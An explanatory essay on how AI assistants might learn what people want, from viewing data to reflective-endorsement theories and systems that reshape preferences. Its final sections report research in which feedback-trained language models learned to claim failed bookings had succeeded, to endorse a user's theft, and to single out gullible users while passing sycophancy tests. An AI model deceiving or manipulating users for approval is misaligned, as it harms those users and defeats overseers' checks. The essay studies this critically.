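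Users who had declared at least one interest liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their interests, against 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they watched the matching videos for 10% less time and skipped them slightly more often. A platform would therefore conclude that following users' stated interests had worked if it counted likes, but not if it counted viewing time.

The figures compare different videos, not randomly assigned groups, so they can't establish that people declare interests they don't really have. The system also moves matching videos up the feed, so some of them would probably have ranked too low to appear otherwise. A separate model judged about 13% of the matches to be off topic. Guo and colleagues did run a randomised test of whether the feed responds to declared interests. When they switched off all the components that act on a new declaration, the share of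 declared interests that got a matching video the same day fell by 33.5 percentage points. The test didn't measure whether users were better off.

In *Shape Your Feed*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that with a randomised test that ran for several months on another Meta system. Users saw feedback options that a language model had written for the particular post, and the system adjusted the feed based on the ones they tapped. They dismissed 1.70% fewer posts and disliked 2.74% fewer than users of the ordinary feed. Offering the options without adjusting the feed produced no significant improvement. The effects are small, and the test didn't let people write in their own words. Xu and colleagues also point out that few users give such feedback.

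How much people say about what they want seems to depend a good deal on how much effort it takes. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, studied 15 YouTube Shorts users for ten days. All of them could state preferences, but only eight got prompts to do so while scrolling. Those eight refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the other seven made about one refinement in total. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed in the prompted group and 20.3% in the other.

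In the unprompted group, the videos people wanted took up 21.0% of viewing time, almost the same as their share of the feed. An algorithm that used only viewing time would have had little basis for showing these people more of what they wanted. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because they had so few participants, all from a university.

In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd rated their satisfaction with its recommendations at 5.7 when they could steer the recommendations in words and 4.9 when they couldn't. In *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people compared ways of controlling a feed on the social network Bluesky. Their experience depended more on whether they could check and correct the result than on how many controls they had. This fits the view that people work out what they want partly by seeing what their words produce.

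### Raters answer a question that someone else wrote

The comparisons used to train chatbots are also statements, and the company that collects them decides what people are asked to judge. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers (Ouyang et al., 2022). It told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

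Suppose a user asks for a persuasive leaflet about a useless food supplement, and raters compare a well-written leaflet with a polite refusal. Under the first instruction, 60% of them might prefer the leaflet, and the noisy-choice formula with β = 1 would give it a reward 0.405 higher than the refusal's. Under the second, 40% might prefer the leaflet, and its reward would be 0.405 lower than the refusal's. The sign of the difference would change even though the raters' values had stayed the same. A reward model fitted to either set of ratings contains no record of which instruction the raters followed.

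Raters can also read the same instruction differently. Blair and colleagues asked 21 people to judge whether a simulated apple-picker on a small farm behaved "respectfully", and they differed widely over what that meant. The users whose thumbs-up ratings went into the withdrawn GPT-4o update probably differed even more in what they were judging, since people can give a thumbs-up for almost any reason.

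Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to treating preferences as values. A ranking of A above B leaves out the reason for it, so it looks the same whether it comes from a considered value, an impulse or social pressure. They add that it is impossible to ask about every comparison, so someone has to select a few. To find out whether a person values integrity, for example, a researcher might ask her to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but the researcher needs some idea of what integrity is to know that this is the right question.

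Ratings are still good evidence of which answers these raters preferred, on these prompts and under these instructions. A developer who treats them as the values of the chatbot's future users also has to assume that the raters resemble those users and would stand by their choices if they had to live with the answers.

### What Mara's answer is worth

When the assistant asked, Mara said that she wanted to practise every evening. How much her answer should change the assistant's beliefs depends on how likely she was to give it even if she didn't want to practise every evening. Suppose the assistant starts by treating the four readings of her evenings as equally likely and, for simplicity, mutually exclusive. It could have asked an open question about how she wants to spend her evenings, or a leading one, such as "Do you want to practise every evening?" The probabilities below are invented.

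| Reading | Chance of "every evening" if the question is open | Probability afterwards | Chance if the question is leading | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference for videos | 20% | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Temptation | 60% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Taste for the mixture | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Idleness she endorses | 10% | 10% | 30% | 15% |

The same words raise the probability of temptation from 25% to 60% in one case but only to 40% in the other. An assistant that saved her answer without the question could not tell the two cases apart.

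Her answer is fairly good evidence that she approves of practising and that four evenings in ten is fewer than she would like. It is weak evidence of how much she would sacrifice for more practice, because she gave up nothing by saying it. It doesn't show that she was thinking of evenings when she is worn out, or that she disapproves of every evening she spends on videos. She may never have thought about a number before the assistant asked, and "every evening" is an easy answer. The assistant could learn more by asking whether she would want a reminder at nine o'clock after a late day at work.

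Taken literally, her answer means she wants ten evenings out of ten. She chose four, and on reflection she wants six to eight. An assistant that took her at her word would therefore be wrong by two to four evenings, and so would one that copied her behaviour.

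## What people would want after reflection

Mara's choices and her answer are each wrong by two to four evenings only if her considered view is right. An assistant has some reason to trust that view most, because she formed it with more facts and thought. Several philosophers go further and define a person's good as whatever she would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. If they are right, the assistant should aim at what a better-informed Mara would want. Someone then has to decide how much more informed, careful and patient to imagine her.

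### A person's good as her informed desires

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a procedure for finding what a person would want after reflection. In this procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at the times when they bear on what she wants. The facts must be supported by the science and public evidence of her day, and nobody may sway her with rewards, threats or loaded language. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. Suppose someone wants to be a surgeon only because his parents admired surgeons. His desire is irrational if it would fade after he repeatedly pictured the relevant facts, such as the night shifts. Otherwise it is rational, even if his friends find it odd.

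In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished a person's "manifest" preferences from her "true" ones. Her manifest preferences are those that appear in her behaviour, and they may depend on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted to judge social policies by adding up people's preferences, but he excluded sadism, envy and other antisocial preferences even when they were true in this sense. Excluding them requires a moral judgement about which preferences should count, which can't be learned from facts about the people who hold them.

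Peter Railton noticed in 1986 that an informed person may want things for herself that would not suit her uninformed self. A chess master has no use for a beginner's manual, but she would want one if she were about to become a beginner again. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want her actual self to want, given the actual self's situation. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Similarly, an ideal Mara who never got tired might want no idle evenings for herself but several for the actual Mara, who comes home exhausted.

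### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to a superintelligent AI that would act for all humankind. He begins with one person, Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. But the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

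Humankind's volition is what people would wish for after four improvements. They would know more, as Fred would if he saw inside the boxes. They would think faster, by which Yudkowsky also means more cleverly. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a much simpler way after another week's thought. They would be more like the people they wish they were. And they would have "grown up farther together", because a person who developed alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what people want.

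The change of character is the most ambitious of these. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but gives a public-spirited reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his decision, so Yudkowsky does not count the decision as part of Fred's volition.

| Account | Facts | Reasoning and time | Character |
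|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | What current science and public evidence support, vividly pictured | Logic and repeated reflection | Desires may fade or arise, with no other improvement |
| Harsanyi | All the relevant facts | The greatest possible care | A state of mind suited to rational choice |
| Railton | Full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances | No errors in reasoning or in choosing means | The informed self advises the person as she is |
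| Yudkowsky | Whatever relevant facts the AI has | More time and more intelligence | The person she wishes she were, after growing up further with others |

Yudkowsky also named three ways an extrapolation can go badly, though he called them ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Mara's volition would be muddled if she wished she were resting every evening she practised, and wished she had practised every evening she rested. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree with it, at a medium one she would need long education and argument, and at a long one she would find it incomprehensible.

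The word "coherent" in Yudkowsky's title refers to agreement between people. He weighs the strength and clarity of wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled wish of 60%. He would also have the AI require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he would have the AI stop or call a programmer.

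### Comparing lives from the inside

To say which life would be best for her, the ideal Mara has to know what each one is like. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that a single mind may not be able to know this. She could read reports about the lives open to her, but a report may not convey how a life feels to the person living it. If she lived each life in turn, she would enter the second with memories of the first, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what the wider society offers. Someone who has already been a surgeon in Chicago can't find out what that life is like.

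Sobel considers fixing the theory by having the person forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. He doubts that anyone would stay sane after remembering so many lives at once. Each life would also have taught her to care about different things, and the theory has no rule for which of those outlooks she should use to rank the lives.

Connie Rosati took the problem further in 1995, arguing that what a person makes of a fact depends on their temperament and abilities. A timid person may know everything about mountaineering and still be unable to appreciate what climbers love about it. Giving her the capacity to appreciate every possible life would mean changing her personality, and the resulting person might have little claim to speak for her.

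These objections are strong against defining someone's good by a ranking of all her possible lives, but much weaker against more modest uses of the same idea. For example, Mara can judge whether a reminder at nine o'clock would help her without having lived as a surgeon or in an Amish village.

But partial information has a weakness too, because learning one more true fact can take a person further from what she would want if she knew them all. Suppose daily practice improves technique, but practising while exhausted reinforces bad habits. If the assistant told Mara only the first fact, she might make a worse choice than if it had told her nothing. Whoever selects the facts therefore has a good deal of influence over what she concludes.

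### When the order of arguments matters

A person may also reach a different conclusion if she hears the same arguments in a different order. Suppose Mara starts out wanting to practise on 7 evenings in 10, and every argument moves her halfway towards its conclusion. One argument, about how pianists improve, favours 10 evenings. Another, about rest, favours 4. If she hears the argument for practice first, she moves to 8.5 and then to 6.25. If she hears the argument for rest first, she moves to 5.5 and then to 7.75.

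Brandt's repetition would not give this imaginary Mara a stable answer. If she heard the two arguments alternately for long enough, she would want about 8 evenings each time she had just heard the argument for practice and about 6 each time she had just heard the one for rest. Real people's answers may become more stable than hers, but order clearly affects some of them, as it did in the 1948 poll about Communist reporters.

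An assistant could average over every possible order of the arguments, but ten arguments can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and it would have to decide whether each order deserved equal weight. It could more safely rely on the conclusions that hold in every order. In the example, Mara always ends up wanting at least six evenings and never all ten. This is close to what Yudkowsky recommends for spread, which is to leave options open where the extrapolation diverges. The example also suggests that a considered view may be a range, such as Mara's six to eight evenings, and that reflection is not precise enough to give a single number.

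### The ideal self as a stranger

Even a perfectly consistent ideal self might be too different from the actual person to advise her. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has to specify the code of an AI. Fred would need years of education, and by the end he would have rejected many of his people's beliefs. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise the educated Fred. Sobel suggests that the ideal self might regard an ordinary human life much as people regard life with severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

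Railton's formula offers some protection, because the informed self must consider actually being in the person's place. But the informed self might no longer care about the same things. Yudkowsky proposes giving distant selves more power to object than to command. If there were an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but it probably wouldn't justify encouraging everyone to fill their lives with cheesecake.

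Yudkowsky is stricter about ordinary human help. He argues that a friend should not act on an extrapolation of someone's wishes that goes further than that person would readily accept, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence calls for different precautions, but Mara's assistant is much more like the friend. It has only a short record of her evenings and a few of her answers, and it could easily mistake its own idea of a good life for hers.

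### Staying one step from real life

Armstrong's proposal hardly relies on what very different versions of ourselves would want. He starts from judgements people make in their own mental models of the world, for example that one outcome is better than another, that an action was a mistake or that someone behaved foolishly. Such a judgement counts only if the person makes it in a "reasonable" situation, which can be real or hypothetical. Someone who walks past a sushi restaurant and fancies sushi has expressed a preference, and so has someone who took another street but would have fancied sushi had he walked past. The second case is a *one-step hypothetical*, because it requires only one small change to his actual life.

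Armstrong discards judgements from outside this range because enough pressure, or drugs or brain surgery, can make people endorse almost anything. The long process Yudkowsky describes also falls outside the range. A person may still have preferences about remote possibilities, such as how to treat plants if they turned out to be conscious, provided she forms them in a reasonable situation. She may also wish her preferences were more like those of her extrapolated self. That wish counts as a meta-preference, but the extrapolated self's preferences do not count directly.

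For Mara, a one-step question might be whether she would have welcomed a reminder last Thursday, when she got home at eight. She can answer by remembering that evening, so the assistant doesn't have to simulate a different Mara. This greatly reduces the problem of the stranger. The order of arguments also matters less, because a single step leaves room for few of them.

The drawback is that people sometimes reach good conclusions only after many steps. Someone may sincerely want to work out her values by studying philosophy for years. If the assistant ignores where that study would lead, it neglects what she cares about most, but if it tries to predict the result, it relies on distant extrapolation again. Deciding which situations are reasonable also requires a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. Armstrong adds that the AI must not be able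 to manipulate the definition of "reasonable", since it could then arrive at any preferences it chose.

### Discarding suspect choices

Economists have tried to judge people's welfare without describing an ideal self. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), start from what a person would choose in different situations. Each situation has a set of available options and some *ancillary conditions*, which are features that may affect the choice but should not affect how an outside judge evaluates the options. Examples are the order of items on a menu and, sometimes, the time at which someone has to decide.

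They then discard choices made under suspect conditions and look for agreement among the rest. They call option x unambiguously better than option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y in the remaining situations where x is also available. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, P* does not rank them.

Suppose for simplicity that Mara always commits to practice when she plans on Sunday and always watches videos when she decides on Thursday evening. If the economist keeps both kinds of choice, P* ranks neither option above the other. It ranks practice higher if only the Sunday choices are kept, and videos higher if only the Thursday choices are kept. So although P* is defined exactly, its ranking here depends entirely on which choices the economist excludes.

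Bernheim and Rangel want independent evidence for that decision. Their clearest case is an American visitor to London who looks left, sees no cars and steps in front of one coming from the right. He wanted to cross safely and misread the situation, so nobody would infer that he wanted to be hit. Mara's Thursday choice is harder to discard because she knows what the phone and the piano offer. Edelman and colleagues argue more generally that a theory of preferences can't itself specify what counts as full information or which conditions are ancillary. Those decisions require a further view about what is good for people.

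Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt that setting aside a person's suspect choices always reveals an underlying preference. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they object that behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he may still feel more like eating cake when he sees it first, and this need not involve any error in his reasoning. If so, he has no hidden preference between cake and fruit that the display distorts.

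Bernheim and Rangel's relation can accommodate this customer by leaving cake and fruit unranked. The objection applies when an economist discards one of the two displays to get a ranking. It also applies to Mara, since her wish for videos when tired and her wish for practice when rested might both be genuine, with no deeper wish that decides between them.

### Protecting opportunity instead

Sugden himself proposes, most fully in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), that we stop looking for people's true preferences and protect their opportunities instead. He argues that it is in a person's interest to be able to get whatever she turns out to want, even if her wants are unstable and she can't justify them. Adding options without removing any therefore makes her better off. An assistant that followed this rule would keep both the piano and the videos within Mara's reach and leave the choice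 to her.

This removes the risk that the assistant overrules Mara on behalf of an imagined self, but it gives little guidance when she wants to restrict herself. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most participants used a feature that limited their own screen time. Such a feature gives people an extra option today, but using it leaves them with fewer options tomorrow, so whether it increases their opportunities depends on which day is considered.

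Someone also has to decide what goes at the front of the cafeteria, or what an assistant mentions first. Two screens can offer the same options in a different order, and under the rule they are equally good even if Mara would practise twice as often with one as with the other. Sugden's approach is a sensible safeguard against taking options away, but an assistant that makes suggestions also needs a view about which ones to make.

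### Reflection in a guided dialogue

Nobody can run a full extrapolation of a person's values, but researchers have tried helping people reflect for 15 minutes. In the dialogue that Blair and colleagues designed, the participant first judges examples of a simulated agent's behaviour and explains her judgements. A language model guesses which features she is using and suggests others. She says which of them matter, can revise her judgements, and then explains one more example, the one that is hardest for the system to classify. Another language model then uses the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new cases.

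The team compared this with a version that used the same kinds of examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. In the first study, 21 people judged whether an apple-picker behaved respectfully. Balanced accuracy, which gives respectful and disrespectful cases equal weight so that guessing scores 50%, was 68% with the dialogue and 59% without it. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, but with so few people the estimated gain ranged from 4 to 27 percentage points.

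Reflection wasn't always the best use of people's time. In the second study, small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's judgements reached 79%, although the dialogue needed only six examples per person. The same method reached only 59% in the apple-picking study, where participants agreed with one another less.

The accuracy figures also can't establish that reflection brought people closer to what they value. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. The version without the dialogue therefore had to predict judgements made after a conversation it had no access to. Some of the gain may come from people clarifying what they already cared about, and some from people adopting the system's ideas. Collecting labels before the dialogue and again a month later would help to distinguish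 the two.

### A graph of wiser values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that coherent extrapolated volition treats people as black boxes and gives the AI a goal that nobody can inspect. The first objection is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, whose AI might read a person's brain state as well as watch what they do. The second seems right, since people could hardly check the conclusions of an extrapolated self they don't understand. Klingefjord and colleagues propose writing down what people care about and then asking which changes to it are improvements.

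One definition treats a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and regards as part of living well, not merely as useful. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the concern for quiet reflects a value. On this definition, Mara might value noticing when she hears a wrong note before anyone points it out.

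The team tried the method on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a boy who won't do his homework, or the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what they would attend to in answering and wrote the result on a "values card", which they could edit. Of all participants, 97% ended up with a card, including most of those who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

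GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Participants each read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser. A person counted as wiser if the new value clarified what was important in the old one, or balanced it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needed the old one in that situation. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new. The final *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

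To find the leading values, they used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that other arrows point to. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. Counting arrows alone, A and D tie with one each. Standard PageRank gives D 0.47, A 0.34 and B 0.18. D scores higher than A because it also gets some credit for the judgement that A improves on B.

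About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value's position in the graph was fair when they saw it next to its neighbours. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two deliberations on Pol.is, a platform where people submit statements and vote on one another's, with separate but equivalent samples. The moral graph scored higher on every relevant question. However, people gave these opinions straight after taking part, and the withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that immediate approval can guarantee little.

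One result is weak evidence that the method can pick out experience without anyone appointing experts. The researchers found 60 conversations in which a participant had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. As the researchers added judgements from more participants, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. Because the result concerns one value on one question, it shows only that the method can do this, not that it usually does.

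The stories are the weakest part of the evidence. The researchers designed them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might persuade people of a change in either direction. A fairer test would show half the participants a story in which someone changes in the opposite direction. If most of them approved of that change too, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' considered judgement.

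The way values carried over between questions is also hard to interpret. Participants selected values from their own question 38.2% of the time and values from the other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise, but they also want each value to give precise guidance in a particular context. Values that seem equally suitable for a girl considering an abortion and a boy avoiding his homework may be fairly vague.

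An advantage of the graph is that it moves in small steps that people can examine. Like Armstrong's hypotheticals, it doesn't require anyone to trust a distant version of themselves. But a long chain of small steps could still end somewhere the person at the start would reject, and the researchers have evidence for chaining judgements over only about one step. The people who judge a change are also not the ones who make it. The graph may therefore show what many Americans consider wise, but Mara's assistant would still have to find out whether she agrees.

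Edelman and colleagues continue this work with theory and proposed applications, using the 2024 study as their main example. They suggest that when a user says she wants to live healthily, an assistant should find out whether she means vitality and joy in movement or better readings on a fitness tracker. They also identify a problem that affects their own interviews. After a person has a long exchange with a language model, it is hard to tell which preferences she would have reported unprompted and which are suggestions she simply accepted. They leave open how to distinguish real help with moral thinking from subtle manipulation, and describe models of this type as still mostly theoretical.

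### Endorsement on reflection as a developer's standard

At least one large developer, Anthropic, now uses the idea in its instructions for a widely used chatbot. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave and plays a part in training them. It says of dependence: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." A user who needs some code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills.

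Anthropic doesn't specify how much information or time the reflecting person should have. Its examples stay close to ordinary life, and it says Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, which is close to Yudkowsky's rule for friends. Anthropic admits that its models may not always behave as the document describes, so the document is evidence of what the company intends, not of what users get.

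If Mara asked such an assistant to find the wrong notes in a recording, the rule would give it a reason to check whether she would rather find them herself. One question would probably be enough, because she has already thought about it and would recognise her own answer.

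## When the system changes the preferences it is learning

Asking Mara whether she would rather find her own wrong notes may make her care more about doing so. Most methods for learning preferences assume that the preferences don't change during learning. But an assistant usually acts on its estimate from the start. The person gets used to what it offers, and their new behaviour then seems to confirm the estimate.

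### How an estimate confirms itself

Suppose the assistant infers from Mara choosing videos on six evenings in ten that she mildly prefers them, so it starts offering them first. In the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the value of videos starts 0.405 above that of practice. Suppose also that offering an activity first adds 0.4 to its value that evening, and that each month of offering it first adds a lasting 0.2 through habit. The table compares this assistant with one that guessed the opposite and offered practice first.

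| Month | Video evenings if videos come first | Video evenings if practice comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 45% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 36% |

By the fourth month, the assistant that offered videos first would infer that they are worth 1.405 more to her than practice. The one that offered practice first would infer that practice is worth 0.595 more. The data would seem to confirm each assistant's original guess, and further months of data would only make it more confident.

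Some of this is measurement error, which the assistant could remove by showing both activities side by side. But after four months of being shown videos first, the habit alone would be worth 0.8, and Mara would still choose videos on 77% of evenings. That figure would accurately measure what she now prefers, but it couldn't show whether the change had been good for her.

Real habits can persist in this way, as reduced phone use did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also reviews evidence that choosing something can make people value it more, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If so, an assistant is most likely to create a preference where it had the least evidence of what the person wanted.

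### Which version of the person counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover such cases. The standard model has states of the world s, actions a and one fixed reward function R. They add the person's *cognitive state* θ, which includes anything that affects how she judges outcomes, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

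probability of what comes next = T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

total reward = sum over all steps t of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

The second formula is incomplete until someone decides which θ to use to score each step. In the paper's main example, an AI system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. He now rates seeing them at −100, but once he believed them he would rate it at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system therefore does best by converting him, even though he would object at the outset.

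Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. They point out that the same mathematics can fit a different story in which the influence looks desirable. If −100 were a child's rating of her first piano lessons and +100 her rating once she loved playing, the same numbers would fit a successful education. The mathematics alone therefore can't always show which influence is legitimate.

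They define influence by comparing how θ develops with the system to how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every policy that is best under it changes how θ develops. They examine eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It rewards making her easier to please |
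| Final reward | The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It holds her to old preferences, and may still change her |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | It gives no credit for helping her improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on her allowed | It may permit little except inaction |
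| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | It can favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that somebody selects as correct | Somebody has to select it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of her that could come about | Often only inaction qualifies |

Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time roughly follow the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. They prove that if her long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best she could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing her. Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait, for example, gets the next click but makes the user trust the system less later, so only a system that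 plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

Training chatbots on people's comparisons of answers is closer to the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after it has influenced them. A model can therefore earn more reward by flattering them or hiding information.

A system that uses the initial reward gains nothing by changing a person's later judgements, which seems to make it safer. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him, and would try to win him back if he began to doubt them. Such a system can also change a person in ways that she comes to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would make him a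 poet and keep him one, even if he became miserable.

An assistant that aimed at Mara's fully informed preferences would be using a privileged reward. The assistant could run into the same problem, because pursuing what a fully informed Mara would want might turn the actual Mara into someone who doesn't want it.

Carroll and colleagues propose unambiguous desirability themselves. A policy qualifies only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

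expected reward of the policy under R_θ ≥ expected reward of inaction under R_θ, for every θ

Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This protects every version, but it also gives each one a veto, including versions that only the system could bring about. If the assistant could turn Mara into a devoted viewer, that future Mara might veto the reminders that the present Mara wants. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between caution that favours inaction and difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

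### Models that learned whom to mislead

The cases of Bob and Derek are thought experiments. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what real language models learn when trained on the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. The model talked with the simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The team treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the updated model.

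The conversations were of four kinds, with about 128,000 different openings. Some users sought support for a harmful habit, as if from a therapist. Others asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and the users couldn't see the error. The rest wanted advice about something risky or asked political questions.

Williams and colleagues call users *gameable* if a model can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. When all users were gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model told users that failed bookings had succeeded. When a simulated pharmacist was thinking of selling medicines from work to pay for lottery tickets, the model called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid notice. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

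The team then made most of the therapy users non-gameable, meaning they rewarded sound advice instead of encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while treating the other 98% appropriately.

A simple calculation shows why training favours targeting gameable users. Suppose harmful encouragement gains one point of approval from each of the gameable 2% of users and loses one from each of the others. Encouraging everyone would score 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 per user on average, while encouraging only the gameable users would score +0.02. The model therefore benefits only if it can tell the two groups apart. In the main experiment it could, because the profiles described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another version, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue,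 and the model learned to use that too.

In a further test, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. When half the users were gameable, 75% of conversations with them were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with the other users. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on the mix, because when gameable users are rare, a model that can't tell which kind of user it has does better by avoiding harmful behaviour.

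Standard tests would have missed most of this. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. Adding safety examples to training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model being trained then learned to talk people out of booking. For example, it told someone who wanted film festival tickets that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each fix.

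These experiments show what training on approval can teach a model, but not how often it happens with real people. The team designed the simulated users to be gameable, and a booking tool that always fails isn't realistic. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users would be enough, which seems plausible. They also distinguish exploiting someone's feedback from lastingly changing the person. Their results mainly concern exploitation, so the results are weaker evidence that chatbots reshape what people want.

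The withdrawn GPT-4o update and the Claude study by Sharma and colleagues provide later evidence from real users. They suggest that users' approval can favour harmful replies, but neither involved a test of whether a model had learned to single out susceptible users.

### Learning from a record the assistant cannot touch

A system can influence people without flattering or deceiving them. Kanwal and Tran regard eliciting a preference as an intervention, because people often form their preferences in response to the question. For example, people rate a medical treatment more highly when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the two figures give the same information. A system that guides people's reflection has even more opportunities to influence them, because it chooses which considerations to raise and when to stop.

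This matters most if the assistant gains from particular answers. An assistant that scored well whenever Mara was satisfied could keep asking how relaxing her video evenings were and never ask whether she missed the piano, even if all its questions were honest.

Armstrong suggests in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that an AI system could learn only from data it cannot influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. Mara's assistant would then use the ten evenings it recorded before it started making suggestions. Whatever the assistant did afterwards, the record would still show six evenings of videos and four of practice, so the assistant couldn't make its task easier by changing her.

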